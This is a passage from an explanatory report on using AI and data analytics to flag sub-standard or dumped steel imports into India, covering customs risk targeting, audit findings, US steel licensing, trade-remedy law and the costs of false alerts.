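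Such checks can help inspectors choose which steel to test, but they can't replace the test. The test results, including those for steel that passed, also need to go back into the database. Otherwise the software couldn't learn which warning signs were worth acting on.

### How many alerts would be right?

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts if bad shipments are rare. This table shows a hypothetical case in which software checks 10,000 consignments, catches 80 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones.

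| | 2% are bad | 0.2% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad consignments | 200 | 20 |
| Bad ones flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Good ones flagged | 490 | 499 |
| Total flags | 650 | 515 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 25% | about 3% |
| Bad ones missed | 40 | 4 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. The results differ because there are so many more good consignments to flag by mistake. If p is the share of consignments that are bad, s the share of bad ones that the software catches and f the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, then

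share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If the software caught 80 per cent of bad consignments and 2 per cent of all consignments were bad, it could wrongly flag only about 1.6 per cent of good ones for half its flags to be right. If 0.2 per cent were bad, that limit would fall to about 0.16 per cent. The ministry has published no failure rate for imported steel, so it is unclear which limit would apply. The 80 per cent figure may also be optimistic, because none of the experiments above tested steel quality.

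Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the same reason. If 2 per cent of consignments are bad, this detector would classify 94.7 per cent of all consignments correctly, while software that never flagged anything would classify 98 per cent correctly.

The detector is still useful even when most of its flags are wrong. If 2 per cent of consignments were bad, inspectors would expect to find 160 bad ones by testing the 650 it flagged, but only 13 by testing 650 at random. If 0.2 per cent were bad, testing the 515 it flagged would find 16, while 515 random tests would probably find only one. At that lower rate, 97 of every 100 flagged importers would have done nothing wrong, so a flag would justify testing their steel but not penalising them.

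## How have such systems worked for customs and trade authorities?

Indian customs has used machine learning since 2020 to choose which shipments to check, mainly to find unpaid duty and smuggled goods. It has publicised large seizures but not how often its software is wrong, so the most useful evidence comes from government auditors. The United States has monitored steel imports since 2003 with a much simpler system that doesn't depend on AI. Neither country designed its system to find sub-standard steel.

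### How Indian customs decides what to check

India recorded 43.5 million import transactions in 2023-24, or about 119,000 a day, according to *Customs for the period ended March 2024* (2026) by the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national auditor. That was up from 41.1 million the year before (CAG, 2025). Officers could never open more than a small part of these imports.

When an importer files a Bill of Entry, the customs computer passes it to the Risk Management System, as CAG's *Report No.17 of 2019* explains. The system may send the declaration to an officer, order an examination of the goods, do both, or let the shipment leave once the importer has paid the duty. In the last case, the computer can issue the release order itself, according to an official text on the tax website TaxTMI.

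A central team at the Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs (CBIC), which runs the customs service, has managed this system since 2005. The team began as the Risk Management Division and is now the National Customs Targeting Centre, with a cargo office in Mumbai, according to CBIC's *Revised guidelines for National Risk Management Committee (NRMC) for Customs & GST*. CBIC also has a Directorate General of Analytics and Risk Management, which looks for risks in customs and domestic tax data.

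### From fixed rules to machine learning

The system used to have trouble recognising goods subject to anti-dumping duty if the importer's description differed from the wording of the duty notification, or if the duty depended on thickness or weight. In late 2017 customs began sending officers some declarations from importers it had rated low-risk, because these importers might be avoiding duty by changing how they described their goods.

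In 2020, customs added two machine-learning checks on anti-dumping duty, according to the finance ministry's evidence in the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee's *Levy of Anti-Dumping Duty on Imports* (2022). One looks for declarations that omit the duty when customs has previously collected it on goods with the same tariff heading, country of origin and supplier. The other compares the supplier, tariff heading and description with those of past imports on which customs collected the duty.

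Suppose customs has charged anti-dumping duty on a Korean supplier's coated sheet. If an importer declares the same sheet without the duty, the first check should flag it. If the supplier starts declaring the sheet as Vietnamese, the first check won't find a match, but the second still might. A new trading company using a new description could get past both. The checks work best on goods that customs has already charged correctly at least once.

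Both checks also need to recognise the same supplier under different spellings. Importers and customs brokers have official code numbers, but importers themselves type in the names of foreign suppliers. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning-driven codification of entities and goods descriptions* (2025), by Vijayakumar and Dhamanikar of CBIC, explains how the board deals with this.

The software first cleans the names and addresses, then measures how similar they are. One of its measures, the Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The software groups entries that are similar enough and gives each group a supplier code. It then groups each supplier's product descriptions in a similar way. Customs can then compare the prices that different importers declare for the same product from the same supplier.

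Steel descriptions would need extra care. "Stainless sheet grade 201" and "stainless sheet grade 301" differ by one character, but grade 201 is usually cheaper. If the software treated the difference as a typing error, it would compare the prices of two different steels. Vijayakumar and Dhamanikar use car parts as their example and do not discuss grade numbers. Customs could avoid confusing grades by picking out the grade and dimensions first and requiring both to match exactly.

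The codes also support several other tools. The last column of this table suggests how customs might use them for steel.

| Tool | What it does now | Possible use for steel |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation model | Compares a declared value with past values for the same product and supplier | Flag a price too low for the declared grade |
| Supplier-Importer Correlation Model | Shows which importers and brokers deal with a supplier | Find other buyers of a mill's defective steel |
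| Post-Seizure Analysis Tool | Studies the companies involved in an offence | Look for links between importers who used the same forged certificate |
| Offence Database | Compares new consignments with past offences | Flag steel from a supplier whose earlier steel failed a test |

Most of these uses would require laboratories to record test results under the same supplier and product codes. Customs would also need to know which mill made the steel, because a supplier is often a trading company that buys from many mills.

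### Seizures without error rates

Vijayakumar and Dhamanikar credit the models with helping to find about 294 kilograms of heroin, 883 kilograms of methamphetamine and 7.9 million foreign cigarettes. They also mention electronic waste and commercial fraud, but not steel. These cases suggest that the system can give officers useful leads.

They don't show how often it does so. CBIC tracks the models' accuracy, false positives and detections, among other measures, but Vijayakumar and Dhamanikar give no figures for any of them and don't say what share of imports officers examine. Without that share, a long list of seizures is hard to judge, because officers who open more containers will find more contraband with or without AI.

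Totals for the whole service also don't show how each case was found. The Directorate of Revenue Intelligence (DRI), India's anti-smuggling agency, has reported uncovering 3,780 cases of commercial fraud involving 4,216 crore rupees. Some may have begun with a computer alert, but others could have come from informants or ordinary investigations.

Customs could measure what the software adds by mixing the consignments it selects with others drawn at random, without telling officers which are which, and comparing how often each group has problems. CBIC may already have the data for this comparison.

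### What the auditors found

CAG's 2019 audit is the most detailed outside check on this targeting, though it covers the years before customs introduced machine learning. It examined anti-dumping duty on 12 tariff chapters, including the two main steel chapters, from April 2015 to March 2018. The auditors drew a random sample of 182,431 from 644,828 declarations and reported 1,205 cases in which customs had misapplied a duty's conditions and collected too little or nothing.

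That is about one case for every 150 declarations in the sample. It is only a rough guide to the national rate, because customs was late in supplying data and the auditors could cover only 18 of its 67 regional offices. Including other errors, the auditors put the missing duty at 86.69 crore rupees. When the report came out, customs had accepted 53 crore of this but recovered only 1.2 crore, which is a good argument for catching mistakes before the goods leave the port.

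Only 32 of the 484 anti-dumping notifications in force in March 2018 covered iron, steel or aluminium. But the auditors listed cold-rolled seamless pipes among several products on which a total of 13.18 crore rupees of duty went uncollected in 2016-17.

Many of the mistakes would be easy to repeat with steel. One duty applied to float glass with a nominal thickness of 2 to 12 millimetres, as defined by an Indian Standard. The standard allows small variations, so a sheet that measures 1.8 millimetres counts as 2-millimetre glass. Three customs offices released 42 consignments without charging the duty because the measured thickness didn't match the nominal thickness. Duties on flat steel can also depend on thickness, and a computer that applied the limits too literally would make the same mistake much faster.

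Customs had already calculated the duty on 37 consignments of plastic-moulding machines from the wrong value, leaving out the basic customs duty that it should have added first. Its automated system made this error on 31 of them and then helped clear the goods.

The computer also lacked end dates for anti-dumping duties. Auditors found 72 cases in which customs had apparently collected a duty after it expired. The finance ministry later told the Public Accounts Committee that the duty had been extended in 41 of them, which left 31 in which importers paid a duty that was no longer in force. Officials said they had left out the dates because a review can extend a duty. The same problem could arise with India's exemptions from its steel quality rules, whose end dates also keep changing.

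### When a flag proves wrong

The auditors also made some doubtful judgments, which shows how hard it is to assess a shipment from its paperwork. At Kandla, a port in Gujarat, they questioned 53 imports of the chemical phenol on which importers had claimed exemption from anti-dumping duty. The exemption depended on who had made the phenol, but the importers had left the manufacturer's name blank. Customs asked the importers for documents and concluded that they had met the condition.

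In Mumbai, the auditors listed 14 consignments of porcelain tiles that had apparently escaped duty. Customs replied that 12 were in order because nine contained types of tile that the duty didn't cover, one came from an exempt manufacturer, and the importers of the other two had paid by manual receipt, which didn't appear in the data. Customs was defending its own work, but its explanations are specific enough to check.

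Software with the same records would probably have flagged many of the same shipments. Better data would help more here than a better model. In December 2020, customs told importers that they must name the manufacturer of any product subject to anti-dumping duty. Yet when the ministry answered the committee's questions, the system still accepted declarations with the manufacturer field empty. The ministry argued that an importer who buys from a trader may not know the manufacturer, and that a compulsory field would burden companies whose goods did not owe the duty in the end.

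This concern is reasonable for many goods, but less so for steel that needs a BIS licence. The licence depends on the factory, so an importer of such steel must know which factory made it. Customs could require the factory's name for those products without requiring it for every import.

The largest single item in the audit, worth 29.79 crore rupees, was a dispute over whether anti-dumping duty applied to jute sacking cloth from Bangladesh. Customs had released 416 consignments of the cloth without charging the duty. The notification covered jute yarn, hessian fabric and sacking bags "in all forms and specifications". The auditors thought this included cloth for making bags, but customs disagreed. No model could have settled this from past records, because officials first had to decide what the rule meant.

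After the audit, Chennai customs checked another 118 consignments of similar goods and found no lost duty. A check this small can easily miss an uncommon problem. If one consignment in 150 had a problem, a random sample of 118 would include none of them about 45 per cent of the time.

### Since machine learning arrived

Later audits found similar errors. CAG (2022), which covers the year to March 2021, found that the risk system had released some goods that did not meet the conditions for import. In one case, the importer had declared mandarin juice as orange juice. CAG (2026), the latest report, covers the period to March 2024 and also found misclassified imports and wrongly applied duty notifications. It put the revenue involved at 64 crore rupees, a figure that includes errors under export schemes.

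These totals can't show whether machine learning has helped, because the auditors examined different goods and offices each time, and no report compares the declarations that the models flagged with those they passed.

CAG has tried to review every customs transaction in the country instead of visiting offices and sampling their files. In 2022 it complained that customs had not supplied the national data despite repeated requests. By the time of its 2026 report, customs still hadn't provided a complete set, and the auditors used their traditional methods in 47 of 70 regional offices. The steel ministry would have to give outsiders much better access if it wanted independent evidence that its AI system worked.

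Government agencies have also had trouble seeing each other's records. DGTR, which recommends anti-dumping duties, told the Public Accounts Committee in 2021 that it had no access to data on how much duty customs collected. Its representative didn't know that auditors had found importers escaping the duties. The collection data could give early warning of circumvention, since a sudden fall in duty paid on a product India still imports in large amounts would be worth investigating.

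Another CAG audit found that the customs computer system accepted declarations that gave one country of origin for a shipment and a different one for an item in it. Such a mismatch can be innocent in a mixed shipment, but a basic validation rule could at least prompt the importer to explain it.

In response to the 2019 audit, the committee recommended more AI, including "cognitive computing", to help officers find goods subject to anti-dumping duty. The ministry had described its two new machine-learning checks to the committee without saying how many cases they had found. The committee also wanted customs to update its rules in real time, which, judging by the audit, would have prevented several of the errors without any AI.

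### The American steel monitor

The closest foreign counterpart to India's plan is the US Steel Import Monitoring and Analysis system, run by the Commerce Department. It began issuing import licences in 2003, while the US had emergency tariffs on steel, and continued after those tariffs ended. India modelled its own Steel Import Monitoring System (SIMS) on it.

An American importer applies online for a free licence, which the system issues automatically. The application covers the product, quantity, value, manufacturer and countries involved. The importer can apply up to 60 days before the steel is due and must put the licence number on the entry summary, the main customs declaration. Importers can file that declaration up to ten working days after the goods are released, so some licences are issued after the steel has arrived. India's rule is stricter, requiring at least three days' notice.

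The system works without AI. The Commerce Department adds up the licences and publishes tables and charts by product and country well before the official trade statistics for the same month, so steelmakers, importers and journalists can all look for a surge themselves. Individual companies' details stay confidential. Publishing SIMS data regularly would likewise let people outside the ministry test its claims about import trends.

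Since October 2020, importers have also had to declare the country where the steel was "melted and poured", meaning where it was first made as a liquid in a furnace and first became solid. This can differ from the official country of origin. If a mill in Mexico rolls a Brazilian slab into sheet, the sheet may count as Mexican for customs purposes, but its country of melt and pour is still Brazil.

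In July 2024 the US imposed a 25 per cent tariff on steel from Mexico unless it had been melted and poured in Mexico, Canada or the US. Officials estimated that the tariff would have applied to about 13 per cent of Mexico's steel shipments to the US in 2023. In March 2025 the US ended its country exemptions and began charging the tariff on Mexican steel regardless of where it had been melted.

This is probably the most useful feature of the American system for India, because it would help officials see when Chinese steel was arriving through a third country. The information is usually on the mill test certificate. The feature still depends on an honest declaration, and a forged certificate could give a false country as easily as a false carbon content.

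The licences provide earlier figures and more detail about where steel comes from. Their effect on import volumes is much harder to show, because the US has also imposed heavy steel tariffs for much of the period since 2018. A free licence that every applicant receives would discourage few importers. The licences also provide little information about quality, since importers don't have to submit test results to get them.

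### From contraband to weak steel

Indian customs has one AI system that examines the goods themselves. In 2022, its targeting centre began developing software to read X-ray images of cargo, according to *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026). Customs scans only consignments that its risk rules select. The software then identifies objects, checks whether the load looks uniform and estimates whether its weight fits the declared goods. An officer sees the results and decides whether the image is suspicious.

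Utpat and colleagues report finding firecrackers, cosmetics hidden among clothes, and cigarettes in cargo declared as air fresheners. They say a higher share of the software's predictions now leads officers to irregularities, but do not give the old or new figure.

This technology would do little to detect sub-standard steel. X-rays can distinguish cigarettes from air fresheners, but a coil with too much phosphorus looks the same as a good one. Steel also blocks X-rays so well that they may not get through a large coil at all, and ships often carry steel loose in their holds instead of in containers. The software might still detect hidden goods or a load much too heavy or light for its description.

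Alerts about steel also take longer to confirm. When officers open a container and find cigarettes, they know within minutes that the alert was right, but a suspicious batch of steel has to go to a laboratory, and customs has not always received test results quickly.

In September 2016, Mumbai customs released two consignments of PVC resin without anti-dumping duty while it waited for tests to identify the type of resin, which the paperwork couldn't show. The test reports arrived in October 2020, two months after customs sent a reminder. By then, four years after the release, the results were too late to help anyone decide which shipments to check next. Based on the tests, customs demanded the duty, and in April 2021 the importer paid about 8.2 million rupees, including interest.

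A laboratory should be able to test steel in days, and this case may have been unusually bad. But if results took even a few months, an AI system would keep rating the same mill's steel as safe while more of it arrived. Indian customs already has the supplier codes, offence records and officers who can confirm an alert for duty and contraband, but for steel quality it would also need laboratories that report promptly.

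## What could the government do with an alert, and who pays for a false one?

Officials could lawfully use an alert to send a consignment for testing or as a prompt to open a trade investigation. An alert alone could not justify confiscating the steel or charging a new duty, because both require evidence that import records don't contain. Officials can also decide to do nothing. In June 2026 the government knew that steel imports were rising sharply, and by October it had turned down the mills' request for new curbs.

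### Holding and testing a consignment

Customs officers need very little reason to test a shipment. Section 17 of the Customs Act lets them examine or test goods to verify an importer's declaration and requires them to choose cases mainly by evaluating risk. A score from an AI system could be part of that evaluation.

Suppose software flags the 500 tonnes of hot-rolled coil bound for Chennai because another importer has presented a certificate with the same heat number. An officer can compare the certificate with the tags on the coils and send samples to a laboratory. If the steel passes and the papers are in order, customs has no grounds to keep it.

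Seizing the coil requires stronger grounds, because under section 110 an officer must have "reason to believe" that the goods are liable to confiscation, for example because they break an import prohibition or don't match the declaration. A failed test or a BIS licence number that doesn't exist would probably be enough, but a risk score alone probably wouldn't be, especially if most shipments with that score turned out to be sound.

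After a seizure, customs has six months to give notice of why it proposes to confiscate the goods. A senior officer can extend this by up to six months, but must record the reasons and inform the owner before the first period ends. If customs misses the deadline, it must return the goods, according to ICAI's *Seizure of goods, documents and things*. Importers who can't wait can ask for provisional release, usually against a bond and security, or petition a High Court if customs has ignored the rules, according to *How to Get Goods Released After a Customs Seizure*, a guide by the law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates. However, the six-month limit no longer applies once goods are provisionally released.

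If customs proves its case, it can confiscate the steel and penalise the importer. It can also let the owner pay a fine and keep the goods. That makes sense when the importer has declared a false value, but it would let weak steel into the market, so officers would need to insist that the importer send such steel back or scrap it. BIS can act separately against a licensed factory, and suspending the factory's licence would stop its later shipments.

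These powers are weaker for steel that no longer has a compulsory standard, because customs may have no grounds to stop a poor-quality coil if the importer has described it honestly.

### What each duty requires

The steel ministry can't impose a trade duty itself, even after an alert. When it wanted action on imports in 2024, it asked the trade ministry, which includes DGTR, to investigate. The trade ministry would then make recommendations to the finance ministry, which would take the final decision, according to a Reuters report on metaljunction.

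Indian law follows World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements on what DGTR must establish.

| Duty | What must be true of the imports | Harm to Indian producers | Limit on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-dumping | Exporters sold below normal value | Material injury, or a threat of it | The dumping margin |
| Countervailing | A foreign government subsidised particular firms or industries | Material injury, or a threat of it | The amount of the subsidy |
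| Safeguard | Imports increased, in total or relative to Indian output | Serious injury, or a threat of it | What is needed to prevent or repair the injury |

In every case, the imports must also have caused the harm. For example, Indian mills could lose money during an import surge because coking coal had become more expensive, and DGTR would have to separate the two causes. Serious injury is a higher standard than material injury, partly because a safeguard duty can fall on exporters who have done nothing unfair.

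LawX's *Section 9A of The Customs Tariff Act, 1975* defines the dumping margin as the difference between the normal value and the export price. Suppose a mill sells coil for 600 dollars a tonne at home and 540 dollars a tonne to India, with both prices adjusted to the factory gate. The margin is 60 dollars, or about 11 per cent of the export price. India normally charges less than the full margin if a smaller duty would remove the injury, so DGTR would recommend a duty of 45 dollars if that were enough.

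Import records can supply something close to the 540 dollars, but an AI system that monitored every shipment would still lack most of the evidence needed for a case. The 600 dollars has to come from the mill's sales records, another market or an estimate of the mill's costs, and evidence of injury comes from Indian producers' accounts.

An alert could help start an anti-dumping investigation. DGTR usually acts on an application from Indian producers, but the anti-dumping rules also let it open an investigation itself, using information from customs or any other source. To do so, it must already have enough evidence of dumping, injury and a link between them. Officials could use an alert to decide where to look for that evidence. This might matter most to small producers who can't afford to prepare an application.

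An early, dated record could also support backdated duties. WTO rules allow anti-dumping duties on goods imported up to 90 days before provisional duties began if, among other conditions, a large volume of dumped imports arrived in a short time. The producers behind India's latest hot-rolled steel case have asked for retroactive duties, according to Mysteel's *India launches AD probe into hot-rolled flat steel from China, Japan, Russia* (2026).

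### The duties now in force

India's main protection against steel imports is a safeguard duty on flat products, which the finance ministry notified on 30 December 2025. The duty was 12 per cent until 20 April 2026 and is now 11.5 per cent. It will fall to 11 per cent on 21 April 2027 and end a year later.

The duty doesn't apply to steel at or above a set price, including freight and insurance. It also exempts many developing countries, depending on the product. The table uses the terms in the Ministry of Finance's *Notification No. 02/2025-Customs (SG)* (2025), with Vietnam as an example.

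| Product | Exempt at or above (dollars a tonne) | Vietnamese steel below that price |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-rolled coils, sheets and plates | 675 | Pays |
| Hot-rolled plate-mill plates | 695 | Exempt |
| Cold-rolled coils and sheets | 824 | Exempt |
| Metal-coated coils and sheets | 861 | Pays |
| Colour-coated coils and sheets | 964 | Exempt |

The price limits give importers a reason to overstate prices. An importer bringing in hot-rolled coil from China at 620 dollars a tonne owes about 71 dollars a tonne in safeguard duty, but owes none if the declared price is 675 dollars. The higher price adds only a few dollars in ordinary customs duty. Software that looks for suspiciously low prices would miss this, so it should also look for prices bunched just above each limit.

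That check has been easier since May 2026, when the Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs' *Circular No. 23/2026-Customs* (2026) began requiring importers to enter a code on the Bill of Entry for any exemption they claim. An analyst could find every consignment that used the code for coil priced at 675 dollars or more and compare the declared prices with market prices.

Commerce minister Piyush Goyal told Japanese companies in August 2026 that the duty applies only to lower grades of steel (Rai, 2026, *Goyal urges Japanese firms to buy steel from India*). But the notification applies the duty by product and price, with no test of quality, so defective coil at 680 dollars avoids a duty that sound coil at 670 has to pay. The duty also excludes stainless steel, so it did nothing to slow the rise in Chinese stainless imports after the ministry relaxed its quality rules.

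In November 2025, India imposed a five-year anti-dumping duty of 121.55 dollars a tonne on hot-rolled flat steel from Vietnam. One producer, Hoa Phat Dung Quat, pays nothing. If an importer also owes safeguard duty, customs subtracts it from the anti-dumping duty, according to TaxGuru. On coil at 540 dollars a tonne, the safeguard duty is 62.10 dollars and the anti-dumping duty falls to 59.45, so the total is still 121.55.

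Other anti-dumping duties cover narrower products, including electro-galvanised steel from Korea, Japan and Singapore. India opened two more investigations in June 2026, one into hot-rolled steel from China, Japan and Russia and one into a type of electrical steel used in transformers.

### Circumvention and origin

India can extend an anti-dumping or countervailing duty to goods that avoid it, but only after an inquiry. The government's explanation of the countervailing rule, published by Tax Management India, covers changing a product's description, name or composition, shipping it in parts, and changing its country of origin or export. WTO members have never agreed on detailed rules about circumvention, so India relies mainly on its own law.

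Early detection may be worth most in circumvention cases. Under a 2021 change to the law, India can extend an anti-dumping duty retrospectively in these cases, as far back as the start of the inquiry. If exporters were avoiding a duty of 121.55 dollars a tonne on 10,000 tonnes a month, opening the inquiry three months sooner could let India collect about 3.6 million dollars more in duty. Investigators would still have to show that the exporters were avoiding it.

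The finance ministry has already blocked one way to avoid the anti-dumping duty on Vietnamese hot-rolled steel by extending it to steel from other countries that exporters ship from Vietnam. Indian analysts say that Vietnamese steel is often a conduit for Chinese shipments, according to antidumping.vn's *India imposes five-year anti-dumping duty on Vietnamese steel*. But the duty covers only steel up to 25 millimetres thick and 2,100 millimetres wide, so a sudden rise in imports of slightly thicker or wider steel would be worth investigating.

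The safeguard exemptions leave another opening, because a Vietnamese mill can roll Chinese hot-rolled coil into cold-rolled sheet, which is exempt if customs accepts it as Vietnamese. Cold rolling is real manufacturing, so this isn't necessarily evasion. By law, a developing country can generally stay exempt only while it supplies no more than 3 per cent of India's imports of the product and such small suppliers together supply no more than 9 per cent. Software could easily track those shares and warn officials before they exceeded these limits.

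Origin also determines which goods benefit from a free trade agreement. Under India's agreement with the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia, a product made with foreign inputs generally needs at least 35 per cent regional content and a change in its six-digit tariff code to qualify. If a Vietnamese factory buys Chinese coil for 500 dollars a tonne, cold-rolls it and sells the sheet for 620, at most 19 per cent of the value is regional. The tariff code changes, but the sheet fails the content test, so the importer should pay ordinary customs duty.

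Importers who claim a lower duty must be able to explain how the goods qualify. If customs doubts the claim, it can ask for evidence and then ask the exporting country to verify the certificate of origin. Meanwhile, customs can suspend the lower rate and release the steel against security for the difference in duty. A false alert about origin can then tie up some of the importer's money without stopping a factory, so it costs much less than holding the cargo would.

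### What free trade agreements prevent

Before the safeguard duty began, an official ruled out a general increase in ordinary customs duties. The increase would not have applied to the two-thirds of steel imports that came from Japan and South Korea, because India has free trade agreements with both countries, according to a Reuters report carried by India Seatrade News.

India's trade agreements don't stop it from imposing trade remedies on its partners. India charges an anti-dumping duty on Vietnamese steel and the safeguard duty on Japanese steel, and DGTR is investigating Japanese hot-rolled steel for dumping. When Japanese firms raised the safeguard duty with Goyal, he told them to take the matter to DGTR. India can also apply its quality rules to partners' steel, as long as it treats that steel no worse than its own.

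### The import watch of 2026

A recent surge in steel imports offers a test of whether Indian officials find out about surges too late. In June 2026 the Ministry of Steel reported that finished steel imports in May were 62.5 per cent higher than a year earlier. On 23 June a source told Reuters that the government would watch imports for at least two more months before considering further measures (Business Recorder, *India will monitor Chinese steel imports before deciding on further curbs*, 2026).

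Officials therefore noticed the rise before a cumulative-sum test on monthly totals would have triggered an alert, since the test would have needed the August figures. AI might have alerted them a few weeks sooner, but they still wanted more time to see whether the rise would last.

Two days after the Reuters report, DGTR opened its investigation into hot-rolled steel from China, Japan and Russia. JSW Steel, JSW Vijayanagar Metallics and Jindal Steel Odisha had applied for it, according to Argus Media's *India starts AD probe into hot-rolled steel imports* (2026). The investigation covers imports from January to December 2025, according to IANS's *Anti-Dumping Probe on Steel Imports Aids HRC Price Recovery* (2026), so it wasn't a response to the spring surge.

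WTO rules allow provisional anti-dumping duties no sooner than 60 days after an investigation opens, which in this case was 24 August. On that day DGTR was still settling which products the case covered. Some companies had asked it to exclude particular grades, but it left the scope unchanged, according to SteelRadar's *India defines product scope in probe into HRC imports*. The investigation should normally finish within a year and must finish within 18 months, so a final decision may not come until well into 2027.

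In October, a government source told Reuters that the steel ministry was unlikely to push for new curbs on cheap imports in the near term and had turned down a request from mills. One mill had petitioned to raise the safeguard duty above 20 per cent, but the source said no increase was planned because steel prices were already high, according to Business Standard's *Steel ministry unlikely to seek curbs on cheap imports despite mills' plea* (2026).

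Imports kept rising and reached 0.73 million tonnes in November, 72.5 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Times of Oman's *India's steel demand rises 7.6% in April-November, imports surge 33.3%* (2026). The ministry published that figure on 5 December, only five days after the month ended. Tata Steel's chief executive, T.V. Narendran, said in Business Standard's *Chinese steel imports remain a threat to Indian industry* (2026) that talks about protection were still going on in mid-November.

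The government had the figures and chose not to raise the duty, so detection was clearly not the problem, and "slow decision" doesn't quite describe what happened either. With better monitoring, the government might have known more about which products were behind the rise, but officials would still have had to weigh mills' losses against users' costs.

Imposing a duty can take months even after officials want to act, as happened with the safeguard duty. The steel ministry asked for an investigation around August 2024, and DGTR opened one in December. A provisional duty followed in April 2025 and lasted 200 days. DGTR issued its final findings on 16 August, but the provisional duty lapsed in early November and the finance ministry did not impose the longer-lasting one until 30 December. Importers owed no safeguard duty for the roughly seven weeks in between.

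The Vietnamese case was no quicker. Kumar's *India imposes anti-dumping duty on Vietnam steel imports for 5 years* reports that DGTR opened it in 2024 and issued its findings on 13 August 2025, and that the finance ministry imposed the duty in November. In both cases the ministry took more than a month to act on the findings, which is longer than a system that gave warning a month earlier would have saved.

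Starting a case can affect imports before any duty applies. Chinese shipments fell from about 0.18 million tonnes in January 2025 to 0.09 million in February as talk of a safeguard duty grew, according to The Hindu BusinessLine's *India halves Chinese steel imports; Vietnam shipments negligible as safeguard duties bite*. They rose to 0.13 million in March, so part of the February drop may have been chance. Still, if exporters respond to the threat of a duty, opening an investigation sooner has some value even when the final decision is slow.

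Both episodes involved large, closely watched flows of flat steel. But late detection could well be the main problem for a specialised tube or fastener whose imports are too small to notice in the national total and whose few producers have no trade lawyers.

### The cost of being wrong

If customs wrongly holds a good shipment, the importer usually pays first. Suppose the Chennai manufacturer's 500 tonnes of coil are worth 50,000 rupees a tonne and storage costs 100 rupees a tonne per day. Storing the coil for ten days while waiting for test results would cost 500,000 rupees, or 2 per cent of its value. If the factory ran out of steel and lost 500,000 rupees for each day its production line stopped, a ten-day stoppage would cost 5 million rupees, ten times as much as the storage.

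Two customs regulations shift some of this cost. One, from 2009, generally bars port operators from charging rent on goods that customs has detained, though other laws can override it. The other, from 2018, bars shipping lines from charging for late containers during the first 60 days if customs was verifying a declaration that proved correct. Neither covers the cost of a stopped production line, and the container rule doesn't apply to coils that arrive loose in a ship's hold.

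Customs could also reduce the harm by letting the importer move flagged steel to its own warehouse if it promises not to use the steel until the test results arrive. That would save on port charges, but inspectors would have to check that the steel stayed there. Letting a builder use the steel before the test would defeat the purpose, since a weak beam is hard to remove from a finished building.

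A bad shipment that gets through harms other people. The buyer may have to replace rusted sheet, an honest seller loses the order to a cheaper fake, and in the worst case a structure fails. This harm varies far more than the cost of a delay, so one alert threshold for all steel would make little sense.

If 2 per cent of imports were bad, inspectors using the hypothetical detector described earlier would hold about three good consignments for every bad one they found, and about 31 if the rate were 0.2 per cent. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the holds would be justified only if catching a bad consignment were worth at least that many needless delays. It probably would be for structural steel, even at the lower rate, but it might not be for cheap decorative sheet.

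A mistaken alert about a trend does much less harm if it stays inside the ministry, where it might waste a few days of an analyst's time. If it leaks, it can move the market. Prices of hot-rolled coil rose by 300 rupees a tonne in a day after India imposed the three-year safeguard duty, according to S&P Global's *Safeguard duty implementation boosts outlook for Indian domestic steel prices* (2025). A rumour of a new duty could lead importers to cancel orders or rush them in early, which would create another unusual pattern for the software to flag.

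### Steelmakers and steel users

Steelmakers want faster and stronger action because they are spending heavily on new capacity. Narendran argued that companies making these investments "should not be unfairly impacted". Steelmakers can also cite much higher barriers elsewhere, such as the 50 per cent American tariff, which may push surplus steel towards India. Prokerala's *Anti-dumping probe on steel imports could aid hot rolled coil price recovery* (2026) reports that the brokerage Equirus expected imports to stay high partly because India's duty was lower than those in other large markets.

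Equirus also gave a harmless explanation for part of the surge. Indian pipe makers had won more business from oil and gas projects in the Middle East and were importing coil to make the pipes. Many used a scheme that exempts steel used in exports from duty, so a higher safeguard duty would do little to reduce their imports. An alert would correctly identify a rise in hot-rolled coil imports, but taxing all hot-rolled coil would mostly hurt other buyers.

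Users of electrical steel are at greater risk, because India imports about 90 per cent of the type used in transformers. The Global Trade Research Initiative warned that an anti-dumping duty could raise transformer prices and slow the expansion of the power grid (Sangeetha G, 2026, *Anti-Dumping Duty Probe on 90 PC Import-Dependent Crgo Steel*). Indian producers can supply little of this steel now, so for some years users would mostly pay the duty instead of switching to Indian steel.

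The steel ministry has made the same argument for its own industry. In 2026 it asked the finance ministry to withdraw a provisional anti-dumping duty on low-ash metallurgical coke, a raw material for steel, because domestic supplies were inadequate and prices had risen. Transformer makers could make almost the same argument about the steel they use.

The ministry tries to satisfy both sides in the draft policy. According to PTI's report in Business Standard, trade measures should be "targeted and proportionate" so that manufacturers can still buy essential inputs at affordable prices. A duty on one product from one group of exporters, with exemptions for grades that India doesn't make, would fit that condition much better than a general increase. PTI also reports that all three kinds of duty would depend on established unfair trade, although the law doesn't require unfair trade for a safeguard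 duty.

Evidence from late 2026 favoured steel users, who opposed a general increase in protection. In November, hot-rolled coil cost 36.4 per cent more in India than a year earlier. Mills' coking coal costs had also risen, so higher steel prices don't rule out injury, but they make it harder to argue that all flat steel needs more protection. Business Standard's *Steel ambitions* (2026), an editorial on the draft, accepted safeguards where unfair trade had caused injury but warned against using protection as a substitute for higher productivity.

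### An importer's right to reasons and appeal

Importers have fairly strong rights once an official makes a formal decision. Before confiscating goods or imposing a penalty, customs must state its grounds and give the owner a chance to respond. If it changes an importer's assessment and the importer doesn't accept the change in writing, customs must issue a reasoned order within 15 days. The importer can appeal to a senior customs official, then to a tribunal and in some cases to the courts.

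In a trade investigation, exporters, importers and industrial users can submit evidence, and DGTR must disclose the essential facts before its final findings. The Customs Tariff Act also allows appeals against the resulting duties. Separate rules, included in the International Trade Administration's *Indian Trade Remedy Laws, Regulations and Rules*, cover refunds of anti-dumping duty that exceeds the actual dumping margin.

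Officers may informally hold a shipment at the port while they wait for a document or a test, which leaves the importer with no formal order to appeal. WTO rules require customs to tell the importer promptly when it detains goods for inspection, and they bar risk systems that discriminate arbitrarily between countries. They don't require customs to reveal a risk score or explain how software produced it.

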